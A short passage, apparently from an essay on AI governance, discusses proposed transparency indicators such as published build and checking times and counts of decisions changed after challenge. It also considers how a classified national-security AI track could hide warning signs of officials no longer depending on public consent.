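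The last row draws on Rosenbacke and colleagues, who propose that labs publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. They also consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of times someone stopped a system. Counting changed decisions would also suit a government-run lab, because officials who never change a decision after an objection probably no longer need the people who object.

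Some of the most important warning signs could be secret. Grogan expects a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified national security track that outsiders cannot see or measure. If that happens, a lack of such signs in public will be weak evidence that officials still depend on anyone's consent.
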